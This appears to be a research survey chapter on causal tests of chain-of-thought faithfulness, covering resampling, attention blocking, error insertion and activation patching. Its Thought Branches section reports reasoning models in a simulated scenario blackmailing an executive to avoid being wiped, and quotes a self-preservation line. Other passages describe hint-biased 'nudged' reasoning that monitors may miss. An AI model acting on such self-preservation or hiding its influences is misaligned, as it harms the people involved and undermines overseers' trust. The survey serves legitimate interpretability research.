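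Because the curves are mostly smooth, researchers can pool data from neighbouring points. Bigelow and colleagues first look for jumps and then average the points between them. For the Llama model, resampled every four tokens, this made 30 rollouts per point as accurate as about 100 without smoothing. But around the largest jumps, which researchers most want to measure, the smoothed estimates were slightly worse than the raw data.

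A limit on rollout length can create apparent breakthroughs. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, cut the reasoning of two small models at various points and gave each continuation 1,024 tokens to finish reasoning. On some problems, a breakthrough seemed to occur midway. Yet one of the models could solve the same problems from the first 16 tokens of its reasoning when it had 4,096 tokens to continue, so the apparent breakthrough was just the point where the remaining reasoning began to fit within 1,024 tokens.

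Bulut's control restarts the model from scratch with the same total number of tokens. Under the study's rules, only one of 178 combinations of problem and model showed a breakthrough that a restart could not match. A breakthrough was plausible in only 51 of them, however, because the models failed 84 and could solve another 43 almost from the first token. Continuing the existing reasoning beat restarting in all nine cases with an exactly matched budget. A long enough restart usually did as well, so the existing reasoning mostly saved tokens.

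### Direct links between sentences

Rollouts measure a sentence's total effect, including everything it leads the model to write later. To isolate direct effects, Bogdan and colleagues keep the chain as it is and block attention to one sentence, so that later tokens can't draw on it directly. They then measure how much this changes the model's predictions for each token in the later sentences.

This reveals connections between sentences that final answers can't show. In the hexadecimal example, the model decides in sentence 12 to check its answer of 20. That sentence strongly affects sentence 43, where the model gives the conflicting answer of 19. Sentence 43 affects sentence 65, where the model asks why the answers differ. Sentence 12 also affects sentence 66, where the model realises that leading zeros do not count.

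Rollouts can also measure links between sentences by comparing how often a later sentence, or one close to it in meaning, appears with and without the earlier one. The two methods agree only weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. The correlation rose to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart, where the effect is more likely to be direct.

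Bogdan and colleagues consider these correlations substantial, given that rollouts are noisy and the methods measure partly different things. The correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 chains, so the methods do agree, but too weakly for one to replace the other. Blocking attention also puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, so some of the measured effects may come from the disruption itself.

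### When removed content comes back

Replacing a sentence does not stop the model from expressing the same idea later. If it does, the final answer may stay the same even though the idea was essential. *Thought Branches*, a follow-up by an overlapping team, measures this tendency as resilience:

1. Resample the chain from the target sentence.
2. Find the sentence in the new text that is closest to it in meaning.
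3. If the two are similar enough, add one to the score, move to the new sentence and resample from there.
4. Stop when no close match appears, or after a set number of rounds.

If a plan in sentence 10 returns in sentence 14 after the first resampling and in sentence 21 after the second, and then disappears, its resilience is 2. Another measure, counterfactual++ importance, compares the original only with rollouts in which the idea never returns.

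The main test is a simulated blackmail scenario. A model acting as a company's email assistant learns that an executive plans to wipe it and is having an affair. The study used 20 chains that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models, with 100 rollouts per sentence. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", were the easiest kind to remove, with a resilience of about 1 to 4. Their counterfactual++ importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003.

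For a two-way decision near 50%, a divergence of that size corresponds to a shift of about two to four percentage points. Chance alone would normally produce a larger divergence between two batches of 100 rollouts, so either the estimates pool many more rollouts or the decision was often nearly settled already. Inserting extra self-preservation sentences also had almost no effect. Together these results are good evidence that the self-preservation statements themselves did little to cause the blackmail.

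These results are much weaker evidence about motive. The model can still read about the wipe in the emails and act on it without mentioning survival, so *Thought Branches* does not treat the result as definitive about whether self-preservation occurs in current models.

Planning sentences had higher counterfactual++ importance, but this is partly due to how the measure is defined. A chain in which no blackmail plan ever appears is unlikely to end in blackmail, whatever the reason for the plan's absence. The measure selects rollouts by what happens after the altered sentence, so it doesn't isolate that sentence's effect.

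### Replacements the model could have written

Most of the edits described in earlier sections used text that the model had not written, such as a mistake by another model, a shifted number, or a flipped entry in a rubric. *Thought Branches* calls such an edit off-policy if the model would not plausibly have written it at that point. To make an on-policy edit, the researcher samples many continuations from the model at that point and picks one that expresses the desired meaning.

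The study inserted sentences expressing, for example, doubt or ethical concern into reasoning about blackmail and whistleblowing. Off-policy sentences were handwritten or taken from another model or from a different chain by the same model, and their effects on the final decision clustered near zero. On-policy sentences had larger effects and, for some targets, eliminated the behaviour.

The study also classified what happened immediately after each insertion. The differences here are smaller, and they do not all favour on-policy text:

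| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: ignored | Blackmail: plan changed | Maths: ignored | Maths: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, different chain | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Resampled on the spot | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored on-policy sentences less than half as often as the other kinds. On mathematics problems, it ignored on-policy sentences most often, and handwritten sentences changed its plan most often. The study suggests that a mathematical correction depends less on context.

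Resampled sentences are more plausible than handwritten ones, but they may also work better because they have a clearer target. A typical handwritten insertion, "Actually, I'm not sure about this", could refer to anything. A resampled one, "However, that's speculative", follows a specific idea about using someone's passcode and casts doubt on it. When an agent chose the inserted sentences by their probability under the model, they still worked less well than resampled ones.

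On-policy edits can only test ideas the model would sometimes produce. A researcher who wants to know how a false intermediate result would affect the output may never see the model write it. For decisions like these, though, a handwritten edit that doesn't change the output is poor evidence that the reasoning has no influence.

### Moving reasoning to a prompt without the hint

A chain of thought can also carry an influence it never mentions. *Thought Branches* tested this with multiple-choice questions and a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain wrong answer. It used the same 14-billion-parameter model as *Thought Anchors*. The study selected 40 questions on which the hint made the model give the hinted answer at least 10 percentage points more often. For each question, it chose a chain that ended in that answer without mentioning the hint.

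The study then copied the first sentence of the chain into a prompt with the question but no hint, and had the model complete it 100 times. It repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. In mediation terms, the input returns to its unhinted value while part of the intermediate step keeps the value it had under the hint, so any remaining bias must come through the copied text.

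The share of hinted answers rose as more of the chain was copied over, usually gradually rather than at any one sentence. The study calls this "nudged reasoning", meaning that the hint biases many small choices about which facts to recall and whether to reconsider. For instance, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the hint was present. A monitor looking for a single false statement in such a chain might find none.

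Some of the rise would occur without any hint, because all the chains ended in the hinted answer and copying more of any chain makes its ending more likely. A useful control would be to transplant chains that reached the same wrong answer without a hint. If those produced the same curve, the gradual rise would reflect how reasoning accumulates in general and would be little evidence about the effect of hints.

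Du and colleagues examined reasoning with the hint still in the prompt. They gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 moral dilemmas and tracked the probability of its final answer. Without a hint, 58% of responses had at least one consequential step, compared with only 15% with a hint. This is compatible with the transplant result, because a hint in the prompt can determine the answer by itself and leave the reasoning little to add, but once the hint is removed, only the copied reasoning can bias the answer.

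*Thought Branches* also studied bias in how Qwen3-8B screens applicants, using a design that takes less compute. For each of eight résumés, it generated 500 chains per version of the applicant's name, took one rollout from each sentence, and averaged the effects over groups of similar sentences. Reminders that the question was only whether to interview the applicant raised the rate of "yes" for all eight résumés, by 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Other effects look less stable. *Thought Branches* concludes that describing an applicant as overqualified encourages rejection, but "So maybe he's overqualified" is among the sentences that most encouraged a "yes" for four résumés.

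### A cheaper method that keeps the text fixed

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, a paper from a workshop at the ICML conference, avoid rollouts altogether. Their method, AttriCoT, deletes one sentence of the prompt or the chain at a time and has the model read the remaining text. It records how much the average log-probability of the tokens in each later sentence changes. A linear model then gives every earlier sentence a score for every later one:

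```
average log-probability of sentence t ≈ constant + Σ (score of sentence s for t) × (1 if s is present, 0 if deleted)
```

The number of passes grows in proportion to the number of sentences. An average chain from *Thought Anchors* needs about 144 passes, plus a few for the prompt. The model processes around 600,000 tokens, whereas rollouts would require it to generate 30 million. Processing existing text is also faster per token than generating it, because the model can process the whole text at once.

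Wei and colleagues evaluate the scores by deleting the highest-ranked sentences and measuring how far the log-probability of the later text falls. A larger fall means a better ranking. On school mathematics problems, AttriCoT scored 3% to 19% higher than the better version of attention blocking, depending on the model. It did better in 19 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. Rankings obtained by asking language models did much worse.

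This evaluation favours AttriCoT because it scores methods on the same quantity that AttriCoT measures. It also does not show whether AttriCoT agrees with rollouts, because it compared AttriCoT with attention blocking instead. AttriCoT measures how strongly a sentence supports the text the model wrote, while rollouts measure whether the model would have reached a different outcome if that sentence were altered.

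Redundant sentences also remain a problem, because a model that adds up scores cannot represent an effect that appears only when several sentences are deleted together. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that interventions on single steps gave negative results because the reasoning model could recover the answer from other steps. Deleting pairs of sentences as well as single ones improved AttriCoT's scores only slightly.

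### Judging importance by reading

Reading the chain and picking out the steps that matter would take the least computation. Du and colleagues tested how well language models can do this. In one geometry problem, the model wrote two very similar remarks about a possible mistake. The first, about the problem setup, did not change the probability of its final answer, but the second, about the coordinates of one point, raised that probability from about 52% to 94%.

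Steps like the second are rare. In the main test, on responses from Qwen3-1.7B without extended thinking, only 1.8% of steps were consequential. The answer can still depend on the other steps. For example, if a model reliably works out part of a logical expression whenever it needs to, that step has an advantage of zero because the model would have written it anyway, even though the answer depends on it. The procedure also leaves out changes that it cannot attribute to a single step.

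Du and colleagues gave each judge the question, the correct answer, the full response and the step to rate. They scored the ratings on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and about 0.02 is chance. The best judge, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, scored 0.065. Because measurement noise limits any judge's score, they also used half of the rollouts to predict the results of the other half. This prediction scored about 0.6.

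Training models on the rollout results helped, but unevenly. The trained models scored 0.28 to 0.30 on responses that ended in a wrong answer and at most 0.10 on those that ended in a right answer. Part of the difference may arise because the consequential step in a wrong response is often the one that states the final answer, which makes it easy to spot. Larger trained models did little better than small ones, which suggests that the text contains limited information about which steps changed the outcome. These results all concern mathematics and fairly small models, so a stronger judge or a different kind of task could narrow the gap.

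## What follows when a change persists, is repaired or is bypassed

Most of the tests described so far compare final outputs. But two altered runs can reach the same output by different routes, so a researcher who looks only at the output may draw the wrong conclusion about the step.

### Five possible outcomes

Suppose an image system draws a room in stages. The caption asks for a lamp on the left, and an early sketch puts it there. A researcher moves the lamp to the right side of the sketch, then lets the later stages add furniture, shadows and colour.

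| Outcome | In the example | What it shows about the altered step | What it leaves open about the original run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change persists and the output changes with it | The lamp stays on the right, and the shadows now fall to the left | Later stages used the lamp's position | Whether the system needed the sketch to place the shadows |
| The change persists but nothing else responds | The lamp stays on the right, but the shadows fall as before | Later stages copied the lamp forward | Whether the sketch shaped the picture in other ways |
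| Repair | A later stage notices the conflict with the caption and moves the lamp back | Later stages read the sketch | Whether they relied on the sketch when it contained no error |
| Bypass | Later stages draw the room from the caption and ignore the sketch | The system can produce the picture without the sketch | Whether it used the sketch when the sketch was sound |
| The change disappears but leaves other changes behind | A later stage paints over the lamp, but the shadows fall to the left | The sketch influenced later stages | Whether the original lamp shaped the shadows, or the edit only disturbed them |

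Repair and bypass can produce the same final picture, although the later stages use the sketch only in repair. The same ambiguity arises when a small change made during a diffusion model's denoising does not show up in its output.

A positive result is better evidence about the original run than a negative one. If the system follows a misplaced lamp even though the caption contradicts it, it would probably also have followed a correctly placed one. An exception is an edit more forceful than anything the system would produce itself, such as "The answer is definitely 12." A model may follow that sentence even if its own steps affect its output less.

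### Why persistence is neither necessary nor sufficient

Kim and colleagues require a step's effect to last until the picture is finished. But a painter may completely cover a rough layout after using it to set the composition, and the grey placeholders in the image pipeline could work the same way. A test that checks only for the altered feature in the finished picture would miss this influence.

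A feature can also persist without anything depending on it. The pipeline locks finished objects, so a blue bowl reaches the final picture whether or not any later step takes it into account. The step contributed the bowl to the picture, but the bowl's survival is no evidence that the step influenced anything else. Similarly, a model might repeat a wrong date from its notes in a final report whose recommendation would have been the same with any date.

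*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies two long-studied puzzles from the philosophy of causation to neural networks. One shows that the last event in a chain may not depend on the first, even when each event depends on the one before it. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The survival depends on the ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder. But the survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have lived if it had never rolled.

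An inserted error can prompt the model to check its work, and that check can lead it to the right answer. The model would have given the same answer without the error, but the error changed its reasoning, and the answer may now depend on the check.

The boulder example also limits what researchers can conclude from links between sentences, such as those that Bogdan and colleagues measured by blocking attention. If one sentence affects a second, and the second affects the answer, the first may still have no effect on the answer. Mueller cites two conditions from Joseph Halpern that together guarantee that the last event in a chain depends on the first. The first event must be able to bring about every possible value of the middle one, and every path from the first to the last must run through the middle one. A chain of thought rarely meets the second condition, because the model can usually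 still read the question and the earlier sentences.

In the other puzzle, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later, so stopping Suzy would not have saved the bottle. A model that recomputes its answer only when a written step is missing or looks wrong has the same kind of backup.

Mueller recommends testing a suspected cause both by removing it where it is present and by adding it where it is absent. Mueller also recommends tracking local effects that never reach the output, because they help explain how a later step came about.

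### How often reasoning models recover

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), von Recum, Girrbach and Akata interrupted nine open reasoning models at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through a correct chain of thought. At each point they made one of seven alterations, deleted the text that followed, and had the same model continue eight times. A model counted as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer. The problems came from mathematics, science and logic, and the experiment produced about 2.9 million continuations.

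Most runs recovered the right answer, and early alterations usually did more harm than late ones. One alteration replaced the current step with a paragraph from Wikipedia. On mathematics problems, the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, was robust to this on 73% of problems when the replacement came 10% of the way through the reasoning chain, and on 83% when it came 90% of the way through. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 93% to 99%, but QwQ-32B was less robust to the later replacement, falling from 85% to 77%. After an early alteration, a model has less intact reasoning to draw on, whereas a chain that is 90% complete may already contain the answer.

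These rates probably overstate how well the models recover in general. To ensure that failures came from the alterations, von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model had solved. A 1.5-billion-parameter model could therefore solve even the hardest problem, and the larger models could probably have recovered by starting again from the question. The study also tested seven alterations but no unaltered restart, so some of the failures may be due to chance.

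A further experiment suggests that reaching the right answer after an alteration depends mainly on which model continues the chain, and little on which model wrote the text before the alteration. QwQ-32B was robust on 97.1% of problems when it continued altered chains from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and on 99.3% when it continued its own. The small model was robust on 67.1% with QwQ-32B's chains and 65.3% with its own.

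Recovery often began with an expression of doubt, such as "Wait". A classifier marked 15.3% of sentences in unaltered chains as doubtful. The share rose after most alterations and returned to normal within about five sentences. Paraphrasing the chain lowered the share to 7.6% and caused the most consistent loss of accuracy. The comparison is not entirely fair, because paraphrasing rewrote all the reasoning so far, while the other alterations changed only one step.

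Von Recum and colleagues tested the role of doubt more directly by adding the word "Wait" after each alteration. On logic problems, this raised the share of problems on which the models were robust by 20.5 percentage points when the alteration at the 10% point was the start of unrelated reasoning. When the alteration was a wrong reasoning step, the gain was less than one point at every position. Doubt may therefore help models return to the question more than it helps them find errors. However, most models already recovered from wrong steps so often that they had little room to improve.

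The final answer also hides the cost of recovery. The following figures summarise the change in the length of the reasoning across the nine models, leaving out the inserted text:

| Alteration | Mean change in length | Median change in length |
|---|---|---|
| Another model writes a correct next step | +50% | +6% |
| Another model paraphrases the reasoning so far | +28% | −37% |
| Random characters make up a third of the step | +86% | +18% |
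| A Wikipedia paragraph replaces the step | +229% | +158% |
| Another model adds a wrong reasoning step | +58% | +16% |
| Another model adds a false mathematical fact | +64% | +20% |
| The start of unrelated reasoning replaces the step | +96% | +35% |

The Wikipedia paragraph lengthened the reasoning by more than 200% on average, but only two of the nine models exceeded that figure. One of them, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, inflates every mean in the table, so the medians better represent a typical model. Phi-4-reasoning-plus lengthened its reasoning by 404% even when another model had supplied a correct next step, so error correction alone cannot explain the growth.

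Length is one simple measurement that can reveal an effect when the answer doesn't change. If inserting a paragraph leaves a model's answer the same but more than doubles the text it writes before answering, the model probably read the paragraph and reacted to it.

### Bypass, self-correction and propagation

An unchanged answer is evidence of recovery only if following the alteration would have changed the answer. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) changed a number in a correct solution to a mathematics word problem, and checked by hand to keep only changes that would lead to a wrong answer if the model carried them through. They then separated open recovery, in which the model's text identifies the error, from silent recovery, in which the model reaches the right answer without mentioning the error.

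All three models in the main experiments recovered more often when the altered number was too high by 101 than by 1. For GPT-4, the larger error made open recovery more common and silent recovery less common. For Claude 3 Opus, it greatly increased silent recovery and slightly reduced open recovery. Yee and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of recovery involve different mechanisms. They regard only silent recovery as unfaithful, because the written reasoning no longer supports the answer.

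Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, applied a similar classification to more than 21,000 continuations by Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. They altered one step in a correct chain, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The result is silent bypass if the model reaches the right answer without addressing the error, self-correction if it detects the error and recovers, and error propagation if it follows the error to a wrong answer. BIG-Bench Hard, the last benchmark in the table, is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

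| Benchmark | Accuracy without alteration | Silent bypass | Self-correction | Propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

Errors propagated more often on tasks that the model found harder. The type of edit does not seem to explain the difference between GSM8K and the other benchmarks. The GSM8K edits changed numbers or operators, while the others made false claims in words, but when Jia and Mu inserted false claims into GSM8K solutions too, only 6.5% propagated. The pattern also appears within MMLU, where every question has four options and the same kinds of edits are used. Propagation there ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in a small set of questions about global facts.

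Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explains to difficulty and only 0.8% to the type of edit. This probably understates the role of edit type, because the hardest level in their analysis contains only numerical edits to multi-step arithmetic problems. On those problems, numerical edits propagated 64.5% of the time and verbal edits 18.6%, so the analysis counts some of the effect of edit type as an effect of difficulty.

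Llama-3.1-8B showed the same order across the three benchmarks, with propagation rates of 12.4%, 62.8% and 65.5%. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trained to reason had much lower rates of 5.1%, 2.7% and 16.8%, which did not rise steadily.

On Gemma, early edits propagated more often than late ones (33.5% vs. 22.5%), consistent with von Recum and colleagues' results. Garcia found the reverse when a stated answer remained after the altered step. How much a position appears to matter therefore depends partly on whether the model has to rewrite the rest of the chain.

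The division between bypass and self-correction is much less reliable than the propagation rate. Jia and Mu had a language model sort the 15,336 continuations that did not propagate the error, and the share labelled as bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across four versions of the instructions. In one borderline case, the altered step gave the value of "not True" as True, and the model then used the correct value, False, without comment. This counts as self-correction under the main instructions, but the human annotators labelled it as bypass.

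Two annotators labelled 500 continuations and agreed on 97.4% of them. Of the 119 continuations that the paper had labelled self-correction, they labelled 86 as bypass. The instructions that produced the 89.2% figure matched the annotators' labels best, so most of the recoveries were probably silent.

Propagation is easier to identify because the answer is wrong, but the automatic scoring made mistakes here too. Of 35 supposed cases that annotators checked on BIG-Bench Hard, 14 had reached the right answer. In a random sample of 60 continuations, propagation rates based on human labels were 24% on BIG-Bench Hard, 15% on MMLU and zero on GSM8K. The benchmarks rank in the same order as before, but the rates for BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU are much closer together.

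Even perfect labels would not show whether a silent recovery was a causal bypass. The model may never have used the altered step, or it may have read the step, detected the conflict and substituted the right value without mentioning it. Phan and colleagues found evidence of this kind of silent repair in models that recovered even when they no longer had access to the question.

When a model recovers its original answer despite a false step in its reasoning, Jia and Mu's experiment supports the claim that the false step did not determine the output of the altered run. They infer more broadly that the written reasoning did not determine the output, and they describe reasoning on easy tasks as decorative. But the true step may still have produced the answer in the original run, even if the model could have reached that answer another way.

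### Errors in supplied reasoning

*Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) compared 13 models, from Ministral 3B to GPT-5.2, on GSM8K. Each model had to finish a partial solution from the benchmark, once from a correct version and once from an altered one. The correct version serves as a control, so the difference in accuracy between the two measures the damage from the alteration more directly than a recovery rate does.

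| Alteration | Mean accuracy, correct version | Mean accuracy, altered version |
|---|---|---|
| An equation has the wrong result | 96.4% | 78.4% |
| A quantity appears in different units | 94.8% | 86.2% |
| A remark attributes a false equation to the problem's author | 96.4% | 93.5% |
| Steps are missing | 95.2% | 93.0% |
| Irrelevant details surround the steps | 97.8% | 97.4% |

Wrong equations reduced accuracy most in small models. It fell from 95% to 39% for Gemma 3 4B and from 80% to 22% for Ministral 3B, but rose by one point for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Aravindan and Kejriwal also write that even the largest models lose 20–30% of their accuracy when units are changed, but their table shows losses of at most 8 points for those models. The models had not written the solutions themselves, so these results concern how much they rely on supplied reasoning, and they may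 treat their own reasoning differently.

Accuracy alone does not show whether a model identified an error, because an answer can count as correct either way. In the paper's examples, when a solution included the false equation 40 − 7 = 89, Gemini 3 Flash called it a typo and used 33. Mistral Large wrote that it would review the solution for mistakes and also used 33, but it never identified the error.

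Another example resembles the lamp that disappears but leaves altered shadows. A correct solution to a problem about an exercise plan reached 45 squats and was followed by a remark that the problem's author thinks 40 + 5 = 4. Instead of adopting the 4, Ministral 8B reinterpreted the question so that the daily increase itself grew by 5, and answered 60. The false equation does not appear in the answer but seems to have changed how the model read the problem. A single pair of runs can't rule out chance, because the model might sometimes misread this question without the remark.

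### How Project Ariadne scores an unchanged answer

Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, tests whether an agent's reasoning determines its answer by inserting a contradictory thought. The agent, based on GPT-4o, first answers a question normally. The procedure then reverses the logic of its first reasoning step and has the agent redo everything after it. A second model rates the similarity S of the two answers from 0 to 1:

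```
faithfulness score = 1 − S
```

An unchanged answer scores 0. If the similarity exceeds a threshold and the contradiction is strong enough, the case also counts as a faithfulness violation. Corrections have no separate label, so an agent that ignored the contradiction receives the same score as one that explained why the contradiction was wrong.

This is a serious flaw, because correction seems to have been common. Khanzadeh reports that the agent often identified the contradiction in later steps and returned to its usual answer, and calls this "catastrophic" for faithfulness. But if the agent rejects a false premise in its text and its answer follows from that rejection, the text and the answer agree. Yee and colleagues would call this an open recovery and not treat it as evidence of unfaithfulness.

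The violation rates were 96% for science, 92% for general knowledge and 20% for mathematics and logic. In one science example, the altered step denied that humans cause global warming, and the agent still gave almost the same answer. It would have received a better score for accepting the denial. Khanzadeh suggests using the score as a training reward, which could teach agents to accept false premises.

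A high score is also hard to interpret, because any change in the answer raises it, including one that does not follow from the contradiction. The paper reports no unaltered reruns to show how much answers normally vary. The sample size is uncertain, because the description of the experiment mentions 500 queries while the discussion gives an overall violation rate of 76.7% from 30 traces. The three category rates of 92%, 96% and 20% cannot all come from 30 traces, since together they require at least 40.

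The results still usefully measure how often the answer stays the same despite a contradiction. Mathematics produced the most changes here but the fewest propagated errors in Jia and Mu's experiment with Gemma. The subject may matter less than whether the model can reach the answer without the altered step. GPT-4o can recall well-known facts about the climate directly, much as Gemma can redo easy sums.

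### Measuring the path as well as the endpoint

A low rate of changed outputs can arise in very different ways. In a simplified case where every alteration that the model takes up changes the output unless the model repairs it:

```
share of outputs changed = share of runs that take up the alteration × (1 − share of those that repair it)
```

Suppose one model uses the altered step in 20% of runs and never repairs the change, while another uses it in every run but repairs the change in 80% of them. The first model usually bypasses the altered step and the second never does, but both change their output in 20% of runs, so comparing only final outputs would not distinguish them.

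*Thought Branches* examined the 128 characters on either side of each inserted sentence, as well as the final decision. In its whistleblowing scenario, 78.5% of handwritten insertions were followed by an immediate change of plan. Yet the effects of handwritten sentences on the final decision clustered near zero, so many of these changes apparently did not last.

Researchers who already generate continuations can measure the path at little extra cost:

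1. Keep the usual safeguards, namely unaltered restarts and a prediction of the output that the alteration should produce.
2. For each altered run, record whether later stages use the altered content, contradict it or do neither, along with the length of the run and its output.
3. Report how often the alteration propagated separately from the split between bypass and correction, and publish the exact criteria for that split.

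Simple automatic measures can help with the second item but are too crude to classify individual runs. Jia and Mu measured how many of the new tokens in the altered step appeared again in the continuation. On GSM8K, the share was 38% when the error propagated and 27% when the model supposedly bypassed it. Some of the repeated tokens in the supposed bypasses may be coincidences, but others may appear because the model used the error before recovering.

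A second alteration can distinguish between explanations that observation alone cannot. If a model writes "Wait, that should be 7" and recovers from an error, a researcher can delete that sentence and let the model continue. If the error now reaches the answer, the recovery depended on the correction. The model may write the correction again, in which case the researcher has to delete it repeatedly, as in the resilience test.

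When a model recovers silently, the researcher can hide the question, as Phan and colleagues did. A model that still recovers must be using the remaining reasoning, while one that now fails was probably working from the question. Neither result shows whether or when the model detected the error. Evidence of a repair that leaves no written sign has to come from the model's hidden states.

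## Altering hidden states instead of text

A language model turns each token into a hidden state, a long list of numbers, and every layer of the network updates that state using the states of earlier tokens. Activation patching changes these numbers and leaves the text alone. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on two inputs that differ in one fact, so that an intermediate step comes out as 8 in one run and 12 in the other.
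2. In the run with the 12, save the hidden states at the tokens that state the step, at a chosen layer.
3. Run the model on the other input again. At the tokens that state the 8, replace the hidden states at that layer with the saved ones.
4. Let the model continue, and check whether it gives the answer that 12 implies.

A patch alters the hidden states that later tokens draw on but leaves the original 8 in the transcript, so there is no wrong word for the model to find. After a text edit, the model can reread the altered step, compare it with the question and write that it is wrong.

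### A lookup task with invented words

In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane patched hidden states at the written steps of two small Qwen3 models. Each of their 250 problems lists facts about invented names and asks the model to follow a chain of two to six facts, called hops. For example, a list might say that the tarn of Bolix is Grunkum and the vesk of Grunkum is Pellad. When asked for the vesk of the tarn of Bolix, the model writes "Step 1: Grunkum", then "Step 2: Pellad", and answers Pellad. In a second version of the problem, the tarn of Bolix is Zorvin. The original list also says that the vesk of Zorvin is Mirrup. If the researchers patch Zorvin's hidden states into step 1 of the original problem and the model uses them, it should answer Mirrup.

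They patched only runs in which the model had answered correctly in the required format, which left 224 problems for Qwen3-4B. Its results at layer 8, their main layer for patching, were:

| Alteration | Answers that switched to the predicted one |
|---|---|
| Patch the hidden states where the model states the step | 76.9% |
| Patch the same states into a random position | 11.3% |
| Patch the underlying fact in the prompt | 83% |
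| Edit the text of the step | 88.2% |
| Patch after the model has given its answer | 0% |

Both the location and the content of the change matter, as the random-position control and the predicted answer respectively show. When the researchers inserted a name from an unrelated problem, the model gave that name as its answer in only 1% to 15% of cases.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane treat the 83% as the most that patching could achieve and write that the stated steps account for about 96% of it, but their figures give 93% (76.9 divided by 83). The 83% isn't a strict maximum, because after a patch to the prompt the model has to write the whole chain again and has more chances to make a mistake.

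The effect depends heavily on the layer. Patching produced the predicted answer 78.3% of the time at layer 4 but had stopped working by layer 20 of 36. Later tokens apparently get information about the step from the lower and middle layers, so a change in a higher layer comes too late to affect them. A researcher who had tested only layer 20 might have concluded that the written steps had no effect on the answer.

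### Why text editing scores higher

Of the 851 steps that went through both tests, 111 produced the predicted answer only after a text edit and 14 only after a hidden-state patch. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (McNemar's test). Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much the answer depends on the written step, because the model may be rereading an altered transcript.

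But rereading is one of the main ways a written step can influence an answer. If a model reads "Zorvin" and then answers "Mirrup", it has used the step. The gap could equally arise because patching changes only part of the step. A patch at layer 8 leaves the original name in the layers below, where later tokens can still attend to it. When the two names have different numbers of tokens, the patch also covers only part of the longer one.

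The results of patching the prompt support this explanation. The names are invented, so the model can get the facts only from the prompt, yet patching a fact failed to produce the predicted answer 17% of the time. Patching can evidently miss reliance that is almost certainly there. If it misses the same share of written steps, the true rate of reliance would be about 93%, slightly above the text-editing score. This correction is rough, but it makes the claim that text editing overstates reliance hard to defend. A better test would replace the hidden states at every layer at once. If the score then rose to about 88%, incomplete alteration would explain the gap.

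The gap between the text-editing and patching scores was widest on the easiest problems, at 20.2 points with two hops compared with 6.6 with six. The patching score stayed between 75% and 79% at every number of hops, so the text-editing score must have fallen from at least 95% to at most 86%. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane take this as a sign that text editing is most misleading where the reasoning looks most fluent. It may only mean that a text edit almost always works when the model has little left to do afterwards.

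Qwen3-1.7B, the smaller model, gave the predicted answer after 54.8% of patches at its best middle layer. The rate fell from 68.4% with two hops to 29.7% with six. The researchers conclude that this model's steps become narration as problems get harder. But its text-editing score also fell from at least 77% to at most 49%.

Ordinary lookup mistakes could account for much of this decline, though probably not all of it. To reach the predicted answer, the model has to complete every remaining lookup correctly, and Qwen3-1.7B had solved only 120 of the 250 original problems in the required format. A model that gets each lookup right 83% of the time would solve about half of the 250. Even if it always used the altered step, it would reach the predicted answer in just over 90% of cases with two hops and 66% with six.

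### Whether the later text stays in place

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, gave models arithmetic problems such as "A = 2 + B, B = 1 + 3", where A is 6. They then patched in hidden states from a second problem, "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 4", where A is 7, one equation and four layers at a time. In Qwen2.5-7B, patching the written reasoning often changed the answer to 7, while patching the problem statement had little effect. They conclude that the model works out the answer as it writes.

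This seems to contradict the lookup experiment, in which patching a fact in the prompt switched 83% of answers, but the experiments differed in what the model was allowed to rewrite. Kudo and colleagues kept the written reasoning in place and had the model generate only the token under test. When the model answered, the text just before still contained "A = 2 + 4", so a change to the problem statement was unlikely to affect the answer. Their experiment measured the direct effect of the problem on the answer, while Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane measured the total effect by letting the model write a new chain.

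Leaving the text unchanged also helps explain what Kudo and colleagues call recency bias. A patch succeeded only in the equation being completed or in the last equation to state a value needed to complete it. Earlier equations may have mattered when the model wrote the chain, but later ones had restated their results. The scoring can also miss some influence. If a patch changed only B to 6, a model that used the new value would compute 2 + 6 and answer 8, which does not count as a success.

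### Networks with a known route

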